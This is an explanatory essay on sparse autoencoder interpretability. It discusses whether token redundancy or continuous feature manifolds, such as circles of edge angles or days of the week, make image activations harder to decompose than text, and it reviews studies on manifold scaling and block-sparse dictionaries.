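Concepts still split between modalities when each picture or caption gives only one vector, so redundancy between the tokens in an SAE's training data can't be the cause. Redundancy between patches might have influenced how CLIP learned to summarise pictures, but that would be an effect on CLIP rather than on dictionary learning.

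The LLaVA-MORE results don't show that redundancy causes the higher error on image tokens, because the starting dictionary, the number of tokens and their variety also differed. None of these studies trained separate SAEs from scratch on equal numbers of image and text tokens while varying how redundant the tokens were.

Such an experiment could use one layer of LLaVA-MORE and four SAEs, two for images and two for text. All four would start from random values and have the same dictionary size and L0. Each would train on activations from 10 million tokens, scaled to the same average norm. The text would come from varied passages of 576 tokens, to match the number of patches in an image.

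For each modality, the high-redundancy SAE would train on every token from about 17,400 pictures or passages, and the low-redundancy SAE would train on one random token from each of 10 million pictures or passages. Individual tokens would have the same distribution in both training sets, so only the dependence between tokens would differ. The researchers would then measure reconstruction error and seed stability for all four SAEs on new tokens.

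The high-redundancy SAEs would also have fewer independent examples, as with frames from the same video clip. Training another pair of SAEs on every token from ten times as many pictures or passages would show whether more data removes any disadvantage.

If redundancy between training tokens causes the gap between images and text, the gap should be large for the high-redundancy SAEs and small for the low-redundancy ones. If image tokens are harder to describe because each contains more information, the gap should be about the same in both cases.

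## What if a feature varies continuously?

Some properties are either present or absent, such as whether a patch shows a dog's eye, but others vary continuously, such as the direction of an edge or of the light falling on it. As a continuous property changes, the activation moves along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. A sparse dictionary can describe this manifold only with fixed directions. If images, video and audio have more continuous properties than text, they could be harder to decompose even if their tokens were equally redundant.

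### Covering a circle

Suppose a network represents the direction of an edge as a point on a circle in its activation space. An SAE that uses one feature at a time needs enough directions for every point on the circle to lie close to one of them. If each direction covers the points within 10 degrees on either side, the SAE needs 360/20 = 18 directions. The points farthest from any direction lose sin² 10°, or 3%, of their squared length. Halving the angle to 5 degrees cuts this loss to 0.8% but doubles the number of directions. On a two-dimensional surface, halving the angle requires about four times as many directions.

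| Feature | Directions needed within 10 degrees | Within 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| On or off | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 18 | 36 |
| Surface of a sphere | at least 132 | at least 526 |

The SAE can use fewer directions by combining two features at once. Four directions (right, left, up and down) can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart would also work, but two would not, because feature strengths in an SAE are usually non-negative.

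However, the L1 penalty falls as directions are added. If the SAE reconstructs each point on a circle of radius 1 exactly from the two nearest of several equally spaced directions, the average penalty is 1.27λ with four directions, 1.05λ with eight and 1.01λ with 18. Each added direction still lowers the penalty, but by less than the one before.

Neither dictionary is clean. With 18 directions, each feature stands for a narrow range of angles, and none stands for the edge in general. If all angles are equally common, rotating all 18 directions by a few degrees does not change the loss, so the data do not determine the directions.

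### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for language model features that need more than one dimension. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped similar SAE directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, days of the week, months and years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles for calendar arithmetic.

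But seven points on a circle, such as the days of the week, need at most seven directions, however small the tolerance. The covering problem arises only if the model also uses the space between the points, for example to represent Monday evening as closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does this. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

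Gupta and colleagues also pushed the representation up to halfway towards the next or previous day and asked the model for the time of an event. The predicted time changed by about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction that is outside the circle and linked to early and late times changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the time of day outside the circle.

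The same was true of ordinary web text. After Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that a sentence causes in the activations for all seven days, the activations formed seven separate clusters. The days of the week, the best-known circle in language models, are therefore poor evidence of a continuous feature. But a week has only seven days, so the result may not extend to properties such as colour, which the team did not test.

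### How much of a dictionary can a curve absorb?

A continuous feature could harm the rest of the dictionary by taking directions that rarer features need. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing a fixed number of directions among features. Each direction goes to the feature where it lowers the total loss most, which depends on how common the feature is and how much another direction would reduce the error in reconstructing it.

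Suppose a circle is active on 10% of tokens, λ is 0.1, and the SAE already has eight directions for it. Ten more would lower the average loss by about 0.000045 each. Learning an on-or-off feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens would lower it by only 0.0000009, so the ten directions go to the circle. But the benefit of each added direction shrinks quickly, and after about 40 directions, a small share of a dictionary of 100,000 features, learning the rare feature lowers the loss more.

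Surfaces with more dimensions can absorb far more. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n directions falls as n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the dictionary's size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold was enough to cause serious harm. A dictionary with 100 million directions found only 3 million features, because the manifold took most of the rest.

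The researchers trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres to find realistic values of β. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, so using ten times as many directions lowered the loss by only about 11%. The loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 directions.

When the distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a property could be faint or strong, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more directions after about two per dimension, probably because their encoders use a fixed cut-off. Suppose a feature fires when the input extends more than 0.985 along its direction. At distance 1 from the centre, it fires within about 10 degrees of that direction. At distance 2 it fires within about 60 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires, so it can't pick out a narrow range of angles when the distance varies. TopK SAEs might keep benefiting from more directions, because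 they compare features with one another and the distance cancels out. Michaud and colleagues tested only L1 and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes.

They leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful range. In two SAEs trained on Gemma, feature frequencies fell roughly as i^−0.57 and i^−0.74. They took this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own formula these exponents make α negative, which would put the SAEs in the harmless range. Firing frequencies are also uncertain evidence, because an SAE that splits manifolds into many features changes those frequencies.

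### One curve, many features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape, like the four directions for the circle. In shattering, each feature covers its own piece, like the 18 features. In dilution, which lies between the two, many features overlap and no small group spans the whole shape.

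The researchers summed known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, four at a time, and trained TopK SAEs on the results. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was about 4. With larger values of k, many redundant features fired for each shape.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied properties including temperature, age, colour and year. For each property, they picked the most useful features one by one and measured how much of the variance the chosen features explained together. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. Some of this may reflect discrete structure instead. For the year property, many features fired once every ten years and others followed the decade, which matches how we write years in digits.

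Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, since many sets of directions cover a manifold equally well. A circle can't explain much of this difference. If two runs each place 18 equally spaced directions on it, every direction in one run is within 10 degrees of a direction in the other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, well above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. The explanation works only if the manifolds have more dimensions or the runs place different numbers of directions on the same manifold.

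Similar arithmetic weakens some evidence for the opposing view that text is built from discrete atoms. Peng and colleagues supported that view by showing that many features of small SAEs reappear in larger ones. If a larger SAE covered a circle with 36 directions instead of 18, each old direction would lie within 5 degrees of a new one and would count as having reappeared. The test therefore doesn't distinguish discrete atoms from slices of a curve.

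### Activating directions in groups

A dictionary can avoid the covering problem if its basic unit is a small group of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call this a block-sparse featurizer. It divides the dictionary into blocks of b directions and keeps the k strongest blocks for each input. A block's strength is the length of its list of coordinates:

‖z_g‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_b²)

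The coordinates in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. For example, if a block contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (3, 4) has a strength of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. One block of two directions can therefore represent every point on a circle exactly, and it counts as one active unit. The pairs of functions that Cadieu and Olshausen learned from film separate amplitude from phase in much the same way.

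Fel and colleagues tested the method on sums of known shapes, half of them single directions and half curved. On average, the best-matching block explained 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, depending on the version of the method, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. The test allowed the SAE only as many directions per shape as the shape has dimensions, so an SAE that covered a circle accurately with 18 directions would have scored badly. The result shows that SAEs spread a shape over many features, but it is weaker evidence of how well they reconstruct it.

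Curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are a real example. These neurons respond to curves at particular orientations, with gaps between the orientations they cover. As Fel and colleagues describe it, Gorton (2024) found SAE features that fill most of these gaps, though each responds to only a narrow range of orientations. A single block of 16 directions responded at every orientation.

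The shape inside this block is more complicated than a circle. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, one part of the block's output completes one cycle, another completes two and a third completes three. These parts hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each takes two dimensions, so capturing 89% of the variance takes six dimensions, even though only one angle is changing. When the researchers replaced everything except the single cycle with random noise, the other two parts fell to 0.04% each, so they are unlikely to be artefacts of the method.

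Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation of the image model DINOv3 to a given accuracy, using either single directions or blocks of directions. Their clearest results favoured blocks of two to four directions. Much of the saving comes from using fewer bits to identify which units are active. Picking 16 of 8,192 three-direction blocks takes about 164 bits, while picking 48 of the same 24,576 directions individually takes about 497. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used only about three on average.

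Some blocks tracked physical properties of a scene. When the researchers rendered twelve 3D models with a simulated sun moving around them, the strength of one block tracked the amount of light on the object, whatever the object was.

### Do images have more continuous features than text?

Some features probably do vary continuously. Position, angle, size, distance and lighting all vary smoothly in images, and video adds speed. In audio, loudness varies smoothly and a voice can glide between pitches, although a piano has only 12 notes to an octave. Text consists of separate symbols, but it can describe continuous quantities, and Llama's activations for temperature and colour form smooth shapes.

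If an SAE covers a curve finely, neighbouring directions should be almost parallel. On a circle, a cosine similarity above 0.97 takes at least 26 equally spaced directions. Michaud and colleagues found few features with a neighbour this close in SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 such features, but in the one they examined, the close neighbour was always a dead feature. By contrast, in an SAE on an early layer of InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 features had a very similar neighbour.

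The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The InceptionV1 SAE used an L1 penalty, which does little to discourage exact duplicates, whereas the Gemma SAEs used JumpReLU. The dictionaries also differed in size.

Researchers could get a better answer by training block-sparse dictionaries with the same settings on text and image models and comparing how many dimensions the blocks use at equal reconstruction quality. If text features averaged one dimension and image features three, the same number of concepts would need up to three times as many active directions in images, which would be enough to explain the twofold or threefold gap in L0 estimated earlier. However, the figure for text is only an assumption, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit for language or video if applied directly.

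### Telling continuity from redundancy

Continuous features and redundancy are easy to confuse because smooth change makes neighbouring tokens similar. Suppose an object turns slowly, and its angle in the next frame is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 degrees of its current angle. The two angles share log₂(360/10), or about 5.2 bits of information, while an on-or-off feature can share at most 1 bit between frames. A modality with many continuous properties will therefore tend to be highly redundant, and if its SAEs do badly, either could look like the cause. Flickering video features are consistent with both explanations, since a feature that covers 20 degrees switches off when the object turns out of that range.

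Redundancy and continuous variation can also occur separately. Shuffling the frames of the turning object removes the redundancy between them, but covering the circle still takes 18 directions. An on-or-off feature that stays on for 100 frames is highly redundant but needs only one direction.

Researchers could separate the effects by adding two datasets with circular features to the synthetic test proposed earlier, which compares on-or-off features that persist from token to token with independent ones. The circular features would persist and turn slowly in one dataset and be independent from token to token in the other. Every feature would be equally common in all four datasets, and the persistent datasets would be large enough to contain as much variety as the independent ones.

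If continuity makes decomposition difficult, an ordinary SAE should do worse on both circular datasets, whether or not neighbouring tokens are alike. If redundancy between tokens makes it difficult, the SAE should do worse on both datasets with persistent features. The score would have to measure whether some group of features represents each circle, because matching each feature to a single direction would count every circle as a failure regardless of what the SAE learned.
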